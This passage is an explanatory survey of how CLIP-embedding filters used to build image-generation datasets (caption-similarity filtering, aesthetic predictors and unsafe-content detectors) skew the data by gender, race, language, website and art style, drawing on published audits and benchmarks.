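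Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The male pass rate is therefore 1.639 / 1.421, or about 1.153, times the female rate. Since the two rates differ by 0.038, the female rate is 0.038 / 0.153, or about 0.25, and the male rate is about 0.29. Out of 1,000 female and 1,421 male faces, the filter keeps roughly 248 and 406.

Women's share of all the faces falls from 41.3% to 37.9%, a modest loss compared with what the jump from 42.1% to 63.9% suggests. The 3.4-point drop is too large to be a sampling accident, because with this many faces chance alone would produce a gap above 1.7 points only about one time in twenty.

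Hong and colleagues checked the result a second way, by comparing the CLIP embedding of each face with those of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who had reported their own race and gender. They labelled a face only when its seven nearest neighbours all had the same gender. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 female-labelled images (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 male-labelled ones (27.6%). This 2.7-point gap is smaller than the first one and only just beyond what chance would explain. The faces came from the same 11,000 images, so this isn't a fresh sample.

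Race is an exception to this pattern. Faces that the second method labelled White made up 66.8% of the raw sample, but they passed the filter less often than faces labelled Black or Latino. Faces labelled Asian passed least often. Within the Black group, the filter kept 35% of images of men and 29% of images of women.

Language affects the pass rate far more than gender does. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, a language detector classed 35.5% as English, and 48% of those passed. The filter keeps 30% of pairs overall, so about 20% of the rest must have passed. The table compares the two cases, with shares calculated from the published rates.

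| Group | Share of raw sample | Pass rate | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces labelled female | 41.3% | 0.25 | 37.9% |
| Faces labelled male | 58.7% | 0.29 | 62.1% |
| English captions | 35.5% | 0.48 | 57% |
| All other captions | 64.5% | 0.20 | 43% |

The filter turns English from a minority of the pool into the majority. This isn't exclusion amplification in the strict sense, because the other languages together outnumbered English before filtering. But the pattern does hold for individual languages, since those that were rarer in the pool tended to have lower pass rates.

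### Languages, countries and websites

Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates after English. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so an accurate caption in Hindi may get a low score. Hong and colleagues extend this criticism to the multilingual part of LAION-5B. That goes a little too far, because LAION scored its non-English pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP, whose pass rates could be quite different. Some newer pipelines also use a multilingual encoder. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025), which describes a text-to-image model, reports dropping pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20 under Multilingual-CLIP.

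Hong and colleagues also found a gap between countries when they grouped pairs by the ending of the web address. Most of the endings with the highest pass rates belonged to Western countries, while most of those with the lowest did not. Grouping pairs by server location gave a similar ranking. Among pairs with English captions, the gap was narrower and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, but many were still near the bottom. Language therefore explains a good part of the geographical gap, but not all of it.

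Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next category. A filter that works as designed should produce this result, because stock-photo companies sell pictures through search and so have good reason to write captions that list what is in them. Popular news sites also had an above-average pass rate, although the much broader category of all news and media websites was below average. Popular news sites in the United States and Britain, including *The New York Times*, did much better than those elsewhere. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, also had a high pass rate.

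The filter thus gives extra weight to material that its owners charge for. Hong and colleagues suggest this could matter in copyright cases, because it weakens the argument that any one publisher's work is a tiny part of the training data. They add that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company filters its data this way.

### Other explanations for the gaps

The group labels are guesses, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to CLIP. Rekognition sorts everyone into two genders and leaves out people whose faces it fails to detect. In a test on 160 faces, the method based on the Chicago photographs got the gender right every time, but it got the race right for only 65% of the Latina women. Random labelling errors would tend to hide a gap rather than create one, but systematic errors could create one. For instance, if blurred pictures are both harder to label and harder to match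 with a caption, labelling errors and matching errors could occur in the same pictures.

Even with perfect labels, the gap could originate on the web, because some sites have more carefully written alt-text than others and some groups may appear more often on those sites. Hong and colleagues accept this and say their results don't prove that changing only the person in a picture would change the filter's decision. Testing that would require comparing image-text pairs whose captions people judge to be equally good. The dataset ends up with the same contents whatever the cause, and the audit's evidence about those contents is fairly direct for languages and websites, where the labels are more reliable than for race and gender.

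Filtering out more pictures of some groups does not necessarily make a trained model worse for them. A model might recognise older women perfectly well from slightly fewer pictures of them. Testing this requires comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

### Effects on trained models

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to select 5 billion English image-text pairs from a pool of 100 billion pairs collected from the web. They then trained the same kind of encoder on this set and on a random English subset of the same size, so neither language nor quantity can explain a difference in the results.

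Models trained on the CLIP-filtered data did better on standard tests such as ImageNet, which consist largely of Western images. They did worse on fairness and on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects from many regions or working out where a photograph was taken. A third dataset, selected with a classifier that Wang and colleagues had trained on their own multilingual web data, had the same drawback. This suggests that the problem lies partly in selecting for a close match between image and text, whichever model does the selecting.

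Leaving the data unfiltered does not fix social bias. Encoders trained on the raw pool associated random ImageNet pictures with "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time, and increasing the training data from 1 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs made no real difference.

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measures the harm from keeping only English pairs. It compares SigLIP encoders trained on English image-caption pairs with encoders trained on pairs from the whole world, with the foreign captions machine-translated into English. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

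| Test | English pairs only | Worldwide pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects by region (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO image | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It also did worse on photographs from poorer homes in Dollar Street, a collection that covers 63 countries and records each household's income. It recognised 62.4% of the objects in the richest homes but only 29.9% of those in the poorest. Training on worldwide data cut that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so most of the gap has some other cause. Results on ImageNet and COCO alone would suggest that removing data from the rest of the world was beneficial.

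Pouget and colleagues also found a compromise. They trained on the translated worldwide data for five-sixths of the time and then on English pairs for the rest. ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, practically the same as with English alone, and landmark accuracy was 45.9%, about two points better. Models that started on English and switched to worldwide data later lost more ImageNet accuracy for the same gain on landmarks. The main pattern held when the team first removed about 60% of the pairs with their own similarity filter, trained on worldwide data. A developer can therefore use a similarity filter without restricting the dataset to English.

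Embeddings also help developers to remove near-duplicates, and this can shift the balance between groups as well. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, studied a common method called SemDeDup, which compares images with one another and ignores the captions. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP embeds every image, and a program sorts the embeddings into clusters, 50,000 of them in this study.
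2. Within each cluster, the program treats images as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. The team set the threshold so that half of the dataset would go.
3. From each set of duplicates, the program keeps the image farthest from the centre of the cluster.

FairDeDup changes only the last step. The user supplies descriptions of people, 110 in this case, that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each set of duplicates, the program finds the description that the images already kept from the cluster match least well, then keeps the duplicate that matches it best.

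Slyman and colleagues trained CLIP models on LAION-400M and on the versions reduced by SemDeDup and FairDeDup. Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed. They had each model identify people's occupations and similar roles in photographs, and compared how often it was right for people who looked masculine and people who looked feminine. Averaged over 52 categories, the gap was 10.4 points with the full dataset, 11.3 with SemDeDup and 10.9 with FairDeDup. In the worst category, it was 30.3, 34.6 and 29.8 points, respectively.

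SemDeDup slightly reduced the average gap between young and middle-aged people, from 6.3 points to 5.9, but FairDeDup raised it to 7.5. FairDeDup also relies on CLIP to decide who matches a description such as "a young Black woman", so it inherits CLIP's errors in making those matches.

### Rebalancing the data

Developers can also correct the mix of the data directly, for example by simply repeating data in rare languages. Wang and colleagues raised seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Māori, to 1% of the training data each. Māori had made up about 0.001% of the pool, so its share rose roughly a thousandfold. Retrieval improved in the seven languages and got slightly worse in the others.

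Social associations are harder to fix, because the numbers of men and women can be equal while nearly all the nurses are women. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, designed a method that deals with both problems. It gives each pair a weight *q* such that, on average over the dataset,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\big|\le\epsilon_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

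Here *s* is 1 if the pair involves, say, a woman and 0 if it doesn't, *π* is the share of women the developer wants, *y* is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation, and the two *ε* are small tolerances. The first condition keeps the overall share of women close to *π*. The second makes the share about the same within each occupation. The team used the weights as probabilities of keeping a pair, and dropped about 10% of the data.

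Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models to test the effect of balancing the training data. The general tendency to rate "man" a better match than "woman" for pictures that show neither was easy to change, because it depended mostly on the data used last. Using balanced data for only the final 10% of training shifted it substantially. Links between gender and occupation faded only gradually, in proportion to the time spent training on balanced data.

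In one test, the team had a SigLIP model choose whether a photograph of a man or one of a woman better matched an occupation, such as nurse, and measured how far the choices leaned towards one gender. For the most lopsided occupation, the lean on FairFace photographs was 38.8 points without balancing and 29.9 with it, so about three-quarters of it remained. Both models had trained on data that had already been through a similarity filter, and balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%. On less carefully filtered data, balancing made models worse at matching images with captions. The team traced this to the method removing a disproportionate number of pictures with people in them.

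Google DeepMind also balanced the training data for SigLIP 2, but the steep drop in its preference for "men" described earlier did not occur at every model size. Tschannen and colleagues found that in a smaller version, the preference fell only from 35.6 points above an even split to 19.4.

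## Aesthetic predictors built on encoder embeddings

A web image can match its caption and still be dull, blurred or badly lit, so developers of image generators often apply a second filter. This filter uses an aesthetic predictor, a head that estimates from an image's embedding how much people would like the image. LAION founder Christoph Schuhmann released the best-known one, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, in 2022. LAION used it to select the attractive subset of LAION-5B mentioned earlier.

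### From embedding to score

RiversHaveWings (2021), a programmer posting under that name, had already fitted a linear regression from CLIP embeddings to the average ratings of contest photographs. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a first version of LAION's predictor, trained on 5,000 rated AI-generated images, and a second trained on far more ratings. The second version is the one that became widely used, and it works in three steps:

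1. CLIP ViT-L/14, left unchanged, turns the image into 768 numbers.
2. The program scales this vector to length 1.
3. The head turns the vector into one number, on the scale of 1 to 10 that the human raters used.

Aesthetic predictors don't use text when they score an image, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether its caption or prompt describes a cat or a bridge.

The head looks like a small neural network with five layers. Networks normally apply a non-linear function between layers, but in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, part of a library of image-quality measures, those functions are switched off. Each layer then only multiplies and adds, and the five collapse into a single set of 768 weights **w** and a constant *b*. Because the image vector **x** has length 1, the score is

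$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\cos\theta + b$$

where *θ* is the angle between the image's embedding and **w**. The predictor therefore amounts to one fixed direction in CLIP's space, and an image scores higher the closer its embedding lies to that direction. Soft focus, for example, can't raise the score of a portrait and lower that of a landscape unless CLIP's embedding already encodes the combination.

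Schuhmann had also trained non-linear heads, some with slightly lower error on the ratings. He chose the linear one because the images it ranked highest in LAION-5B looked best "in our subjective view".

LAION then published nested subsets of its English pairs, cut at different scores:

| Minimum score | Images | Share of 2.37 billion English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
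| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Most scores fall in a narrow band, so raising the cutoff from 5 to 6 removes 98% of what passed at 5. Scores from the two versions also aren't directly comparable. A cutoff of 5 keeps about 43% of English pairs under the first version, based on LAION's published counts, and 25% under the second.

According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained for 431,000 steps on images with no aesthetic cutoff, then for 740,000 steps on images scoring about 5 or more. Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a lower cutoff of 4.5 from the start, according to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* page. Researchers mostly use the 6.5 subset to fine-tune generators that already work. They also use the predictor to grade finished images, and some train generators to produce images that score higher.

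### The ratings behind the score

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed how Schuhmann built the predictor. They worked from public traces, including LAION's announcement, code repositories and an unlisted ten-minute video that they found through LAION's chat server. The ratings came from three datasets:

| | Contest photographs (AVA) | Generated images (SAC) | Logos (LAION-Logos) |
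|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Users of a photo-contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |

The contest site, dpchallenge.com, is in English, and the photographs date from 2002 to 2012. For the second dataset, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, volunteers generated pictures with a chat bot and rated them. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, most of them probably live in the United States and Europe, and their taste will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric" pictures. Schuhmann collected the logos so that the predictor would cope better with images containing text.

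Most of the generated images and logos have only one rating. The head learned from average scores, so one volunteer's opinion of a generated picture could count as much as the average of 200 votes on a photograph. A single rating is a noisy measure of what people in general like. The small number of volunteers is a bigger concern, because noise alone wouldn't favour any particular kind of picture, but the volunteers' shared tastes don't average out.

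### Contest scores without the contest

LAION describes its predictor as estimating how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The photographs have many votes, but the contest site's members were answering a different question when they cast them. They vote on entries to a challenge with a set theme, such as "Skyscape", and the best entries in each challenge win prizes.

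*AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that average scores varied with the theme. The challenges "At Rest" (4.75), "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80) and "Pain" (4.82) were among the lowest-scoring, while challenge averages generally clustered around 5.5, the middle of the scale.

Suppose that a photograph of a grieving man gets 5.3 in "Despair", where the average is 4.8, and a photograph of a lake gets 5.3 in a challenge where the average is 5.8. The first photograph did better relative to its competition, but the head is trained on the same target score for both and isn't given their themes. Across thousands of such examples, it can learn to give gloomy subjects lower scores, even if voters thought the photographers had handled them well.

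Subtracting each challenge's average score would remove this effect, but also some real differences in quality. Two of the five highest-scoring challenges were open only to previous prize winners, who presumably took better pictures. Murray and colleagues attribute the low scores for "Despair" to its mood, but the theme might have attracted weaker entries.

Averaging the votes on a single photograph also loses information. One entry to a challenge called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale, because some voters found it funny and others apparently found it rude. Murray and colleagues noticed that photographs that divided voters were often unconventional in style or subject. They published the full spread of votes for every image, but the predictor learned from the averages, which can be the same for a divisive picture and one that everybody found ordinary.

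LAION's question asks whether people like a picture, which isn't obviously the same as finding it beautiful. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that no literature supports the question as a measure of aesthetics. Offerman compared it with better-supported alternatives in crowdsourced experiments. It did as well as the others, and asking people to rank images did worse. The predictor's scores agreed only partly with people's ratings, and the mismatches were clearest at the extremes. The region participants came from made no detectable difference to their ratings. The samples were small and every image showed a building, so the thesis can't rule out modest differences between the questions or between regions.

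### The audit of three image collections

Taylor and colleagues also examined which images the finished predictor scored 6.5 or higher. They used the 1.2 billion images in LAION's 4.5 subset, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mainly Western art.

For the LAION images, they searched captions for identity words and calculated the **pointwise mutual information** (PMI) between each word and the top subset. For a word *w* and the set *S* of images scoring at least 6.5,

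$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,S)=\log\frac{P(w,S)}{P(w)\,P(S)}$$

The numerator is the share of all images that have the word in their caption and score at least 6.5. The denominator is what that share would be if word and score were unrelated. A PMI of 0 means the word appears in the top subset as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means it appears less often.

"Latino" and its variants occur in 26 captions in the top subset and have a PMI of −0.95. If the PMI uses natural logarithms, chance would have produced about 67 captions (26 / e^−0.95). If it uses base-2 logarithms, the expected number is about 50 (26 / 2^−0.95). Random variation in a count of 26 is roughly plus or minus 10, so there is a real shortfall either way.

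"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the words tested and appeared in 15,706 captions, about 2.5% of the top subset. Words for men, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than chance predicts. Only 20 captions mention lesbians, nine mention transgender people and none uses "non-binary".

At the museum, only 177 images scored 6.5 or more, and 11 of the 19 departments had none. These are some of the departments, with the shares calculated from the published counts:

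| Department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6 or more | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0.01% | 0 |
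| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

On WikiArt, 634 of 10,733 realist works (5.9%) reached 6.5, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The median score was 5.87 for the realist works and 4.94 for the abstract paintings. Nearly every work by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, French painters of city scenes, scored above 6.5, but only one of Picasso's 762 works and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did.

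### Reading the results as a gaze

Taylor and colleagues interpret these scores as an "algorithmic gaze" with three parts: an imperial gaze that judges art by white Western taste, a realist gaze, and a male gaze. The scores support some of these parts better than others, though the scores are not in dispute.

A preference for flat pictures over objects would explain the museum figures at least as well as a preference for Western art. Greek and Roman Art, the source of much of the Western canon, has the lowest median score of any department. European sculpture and decorative arts scored 6 or higher less often than Islamic art. Of the 177 top images, 173 were oil paintings, woodblock prints, watercolours or photographs. For a vase or a helmet, the predictor scores a catalogue photograph of the object, usually against a plain background. A low score is weak evidence of how the predictor would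 rate the same culture's pictures. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern.

Japanese art does not fit the imperial reading easily. Sixty of the top images are Japanese woodblock prints, and Hokusai and Hiroshige have more works at 6.5 than any other artists. Taylor and colleagues respond that "eastern" aesthetics have long fascinated Western artists. That may be true, but if high scores for Japanese art and low scores for Islamic art both count as evidence of Western taste, the museum data can hardly count against the theory. A fairer test would compare, for example, Persian or Chinese paintings with European paintings of similar subjects. Culture might still matter in that test, because Taylor and colleagues found no Chinese or Indian artists at the top even though the Asian department also holds their paintings.

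The caption results are also hard to interpret because they depend on what people write as well as what the images show. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions may not mention that someone is white, so those that do are unrepresentative, and "white" can also describe a wall or a shirt. The mix of websites also changes with the score. Shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts supply much of the 4.5 subset, while sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are more prominent at 6.5. If people on those sites title more pictures "Portrait of a woman", the PMI for "woman" rises even if the predictor scores men and women alike. Comparing pictures of men and women from the same site would help to separate the effect of the site mix from any bias in the predictor.

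Even if the predictor does favour women, the evidence for a male gaze is mixed. Taylor and colleagues cite the art critic John Berger for the idea, which he developed largely from the female nude in European painting. Yet nude paintings are among the lowest-scoring genres on WikiArt. Only three of 1,923 nudes reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. But Murray and colleagues found that four of the five contest challenges with the most votes per image involved nudes or lingerie. These subjects drew the site's voters, though the vote counts don't show how highly they scored the images.

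The preference for realistic pictures has the best support, but Taylor and colleagues' proposed label for it, "photorealism", is probably too narrow. Impressionist paintings look less like photographs than realist ones do, yet their median score is slightly higher (5.89 against 5.87). Dalí, who often painted impossible scenes in minute detail, scores poorly. Ordinary, recognisable subjects such as streets, landscapes and faces seem to matter as much as a realistic finish.

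Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested the predictor on 210 real photographs of faces, making the skin lighter or darker in small steps. The untouched photograph tended to score highest. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the score about as much as changing the skin did, and blurring the whole picture lowered it about six times as much. Xu treats this as independent support for the photorealism reading. The results show that the predictor penalises some kinds of damage to a photograph, but a painting isn't a damaged photograph, so they can't explain the low scores for abstract art.

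The source of the preferences is even less certain. Most of the training images are photographs, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that this explains the realism. They also argue that the predictor reflects one man's taste, since Schuhmann chose the datasets and the final head by eye. His choices mattered, but every candidate head had to fit other people's ratings. CLIP may also contribute, because a linear head can only reward differences that the embedding already represents. Retraining the head on ratings from different people, and separately on the original ratings with a different encoder, would show how much the ratings and the encoder each contribute.

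The audit's cutoff of 6.5 also makes its results less applicable to Stable Diffusion, whose first version used a cutoff of 5. The museum medians give a rough idea of what the lower cutoff would remove. In 15 of the 19 departments the median is below 5, so more than half of their images would still fail, while most European paintings would pass. The lower cutoff would remove only slightly more than half of the abstract paintings, whose median is 4.94, rather than all of them.

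### Aesthetic filters in 2026

LAION had not released a newer aesthetic model by January 2026, and developers still use the old scores. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) describes selecting LAION-5B images with an aesthetic score above 5, as Stable Diffusion's developers did three years earlier. Other teams have moved to newer scorers. *Fine-T2I* (2026), an open dataset for fine-tuning generators, uses Aesthetic Predictor V2.5 with a cutoff of 6.5 to filter its real photographs. Its creators started with sites such as Unsplash, where people had already chosen the pictures, because automatic scorers can be unpredictable on professional photography.

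Images can also be scored without human ratings. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes a method that compares each image's embedding with short texts such as "a beautiful high quality photograph" and with negative prompts, then converts the average cosines into a probability. The team kept images with a probability above 0.05, a lenient cutoff. This method avoids relying on a small group of raters, but it depends entirely on CLIP-style associations with the word "beautiful", and two of the three positive prompts explicitly mention a photograph.

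Some large projects train their own scorer. *WeLM-Image* (2026) based its scorer on comparisons between pairs of images, in the style of Elo ratings in chess, which rise with each win. Comparisons avoid the problem that people use numerical scales differently, though the result still depends on who does the comparing.

Other pipelines use a vision-language judge, a generative model that takes an image as input and answers questions about it. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) uses both an aesthetic predictor and a judge. Its pipeline first requires an aesthetic score of at least 3.0, then raises the minimum to 4.6 at higher resolutions. The last stages add a judge called ArtiMuse and keep only images that score above 60, and later above 65.

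*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, to rate every image from 0 to 100 on aesthetics, technical quality, richness of structure and how well it follows the prompt. For each rating, the model chooses among four bands, such as 51–75, and the score is the average of the bands weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The filter first discards images with missing or illegible text and those that score below 60 for following the prompt, so unlike LAION's predictor, it can reject an attractive image that doesn't match its prompt. It then keeps the top 70% by aesthetic score.

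## Unsafe-content detectors built on encoder embeddings

A head on CLIP's embeddings can detect unsafe content as well as predict beauty. Developers run these detectors on training data and on generated images. Many are labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), which usually means sexual content but can also cover violence.

### Three detectors on one encoder

LAION's NSFW detector, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker all start from a CLIP image embedding but use it in different ways.

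LAION's detector is a small neural network that turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *UnsafeBench* that it mainly detects nudity and sexual content and was trained on images from LAION-400M.

Q16 takes its name from question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend or distress people. Its developers began with the text embeddings of two sentences, one calling the image positive and one calling it negative. They then adjusted the numbers in both embeddings to fit 2,941 pictures that people had rated as morally good or bad. The adjusted vectors no longer correspond to any actual words. If **p** is the positive vector, **n** the negative one and **x** the image, all scaled to length 1, Q16 flags the image when

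$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n} > \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{n}-\mathbf{p}) > 0$$

Q16 therefore scores images along one direction in CLIP's embedding space, as LAION's aesthetic predictor does. Q16 uses its one direction to represent harm, inequality, degradation and deception.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker involves no training on labelled images, only a list of fixed vectors. Its developers didn't document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the published code:

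1. The generator produces an image, and CLIP's image encoder embeds it.
2. The program computes the cosine between this embedding and each of three "special care" vectors. If any of them is close enough, the program lowers the thresholds used in the next step.
3. The program computes the cosine between the image embedding and each of 17 concept vectors, which are CLIP embeddings of short texts. Every concept has its own threshold.
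4. If the cosine for any concept is above its threshold, the user gets a black picture instead of the image.

In symbols, with concept vectors **c**ᵢ and thresholds *τ*ᵢ, the checker blocks the image if

$$\max_i\,\big(\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{c}_i)-\tau_i+\delta\big) > 0$$

where *δ* is 0 for most images and a small positive number when a special-care vector is near. Separate thresholds make sense for CLIP, because a cosine that is high for one text may be ordinary for another.

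The published code contained the 17 vectors but not the texts behind them. Rando and colleagues embedded long lists of candidate words and compared them with the vectors, recovering 15 of the texts exactly and finding very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the checker let violent and gory images through. The three special-care concepts described children, so they make the checker stricter about sexual content but add no check for violence.

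The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit language. One of LAION's code repositories contained a plain list of the words, but with no explanation that Stable Diffusion used it. As a result, a company that built a product on Stable Diffusion in 2022 had no documentation from which to learn that it needed a separate filter for violence.

### Accuracy by category

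Qu and colleagues tested these detectors on about 10,000 images, some from LAION-5B and some from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled each image as safe or unsafe, using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator. Their agreement was only moderate (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so even an excellent detector would disagree with some of the labels.

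The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe images that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table compares the three encoder-based detectors with two vision-language judges (the open model LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4V). A dash marks a category outside the detector's scope.

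| Category | LAION's detector | Q16 | Stable Diffusion checker | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.74 | – | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Shocking | – | 0.78 | – | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Violence | – | 0.65 | – | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Illegal activity | – | 0.57 | – | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 0.45 | 0.48 | – | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.48 | – | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hate | – | 0.53 | – | 0.21 | 0.42 |

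About 40% of the images are unsafe, so a detector that flagged every image would have a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.57. GPT-4V scored 0.71 over all categories combined, but LLaVA scored 0.55, below that baseline, so a vision-language judge is not necessarily better than a head on CLIP.

Q16 beat GPT-4V on hateful images because it wrongly flagged fewer safe images (17% versus 43%), even though it missed more hateful ones (31% versus 14%). A platform that mainly wants to keep hate symbols out might still prefer GPT-4V, though both models missed some swastika tattoos.

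Detectors trained on photographs did worse on AI-generated images. LAION's detector scored 0.78 on sexual images from the web but 0.68 on those from Lexica. Stable Diffusion's checker, which is meant to screen generated images, fell from 0.83 to 0.73. Qu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to painterly styles and to images made up of several smaller ones, both common on Lexica.

The same study gives some evidence on whether the encoder or the training labels are the weak point. Qu and colleagues trained three new detectors on most of their own images, then tested the detectors on the remaining images and on five other datasets. The last column is the unweighted average of the five published scores.

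| Detector | Held-out UnsafeBench images | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads on CLIP | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Learned prompts on CLIP, as in Q16 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4V, not fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.79 |

With suitable labels, classifier heads on CLIP embeddings matched a fine-tuned LLaVA judge on familiar kinds of images, and learned prompts nearly matched it on unfamiliar ones. CLIP's embeddings evidently contain a good deal of information about violence, self-harm and hate, but the older detectors mostly lacked the training examples to use it. LLaVA also processes images with a CLIP encoder, so this isn't a clean comparison between encoders and judges.

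Newer tests show that the original detectors are narrow. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran them on six datasets, each covering one kind of unsafe image. LAION's detector was right on 85% of the sexual images but none of the weapons, while Q16 was right on 67% of the weapons and 6.5% of the sexual images. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 72% to 94% across the six datasets, but it took about five seconds per image, compared with a tenth of a second for LAION's detector.

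### Judges that read a policy

Large judges used to be too expensive for cleaning web-scale data. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 per 1,000 images for GPT-4V, and at that rate LAION-5B would cost about $117 million. Smaller judges trained for the task are now cheap enough to use at this scale.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned open models on about 4,600 examples. The user supplies an image and a written policy with nine categories, such as "Weapons or Substance Abuse", each listing what is and isn't allowed. The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a short explanation. Editing the policy to permit cannabis, for example, can change the rating without retraining, whereas an encoder-based head has its policy fixed in its weights.

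The larger LlavaGuard model reached 91% accuracy on its developers' own test set, averaged over safe and unsafe images, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. It flagged about 20,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million images, whereas Q16 had flagged more than 40,000. ImageNet has categories for rifles and tanks, and Helff and colleagues looked through the images and found that Q16 didn't separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

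Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) introduces an alternative to LlavaGuard for detecting sexual, violent and dangerous content. It outputs a probability, so the user can choose how strict to be. Google's comparison of the two models shows how much a score depends on the policy behind the labels. On Google's test images for sexual content, LlavaGuard had a precision of 48% with its own policy and 67% with Google's. ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 88%, with slightly lower recall.

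Google relabelled part of UnsafeBench under its own policies, and many images previously labelled unsafe no longer counted as unsafe. Of the images Google considered free of violence, LlavaGuard, using its own policy, flagged 87% and ShieldGemma 2 flagged 4%. The comparison favours ShieldGemma 2, because Google trained it to follow Google's policy. The images also came from categories that other people had considered suspect. LlavaGuard flags far fewer ordinary pictures, with a rate of 1.5% on ImageNet.

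Relabelling may also help explain why ShieldGemma 2 has two different published F1 scores on UnsafeBench's sexual images. Google reports 64%, while *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a filter for children's devices, reports 77% on a larger set of 1,054 images. Ranking detectors is only meaningful if they are all designed to enforce the same rules.

### False alarms on art and on particular people

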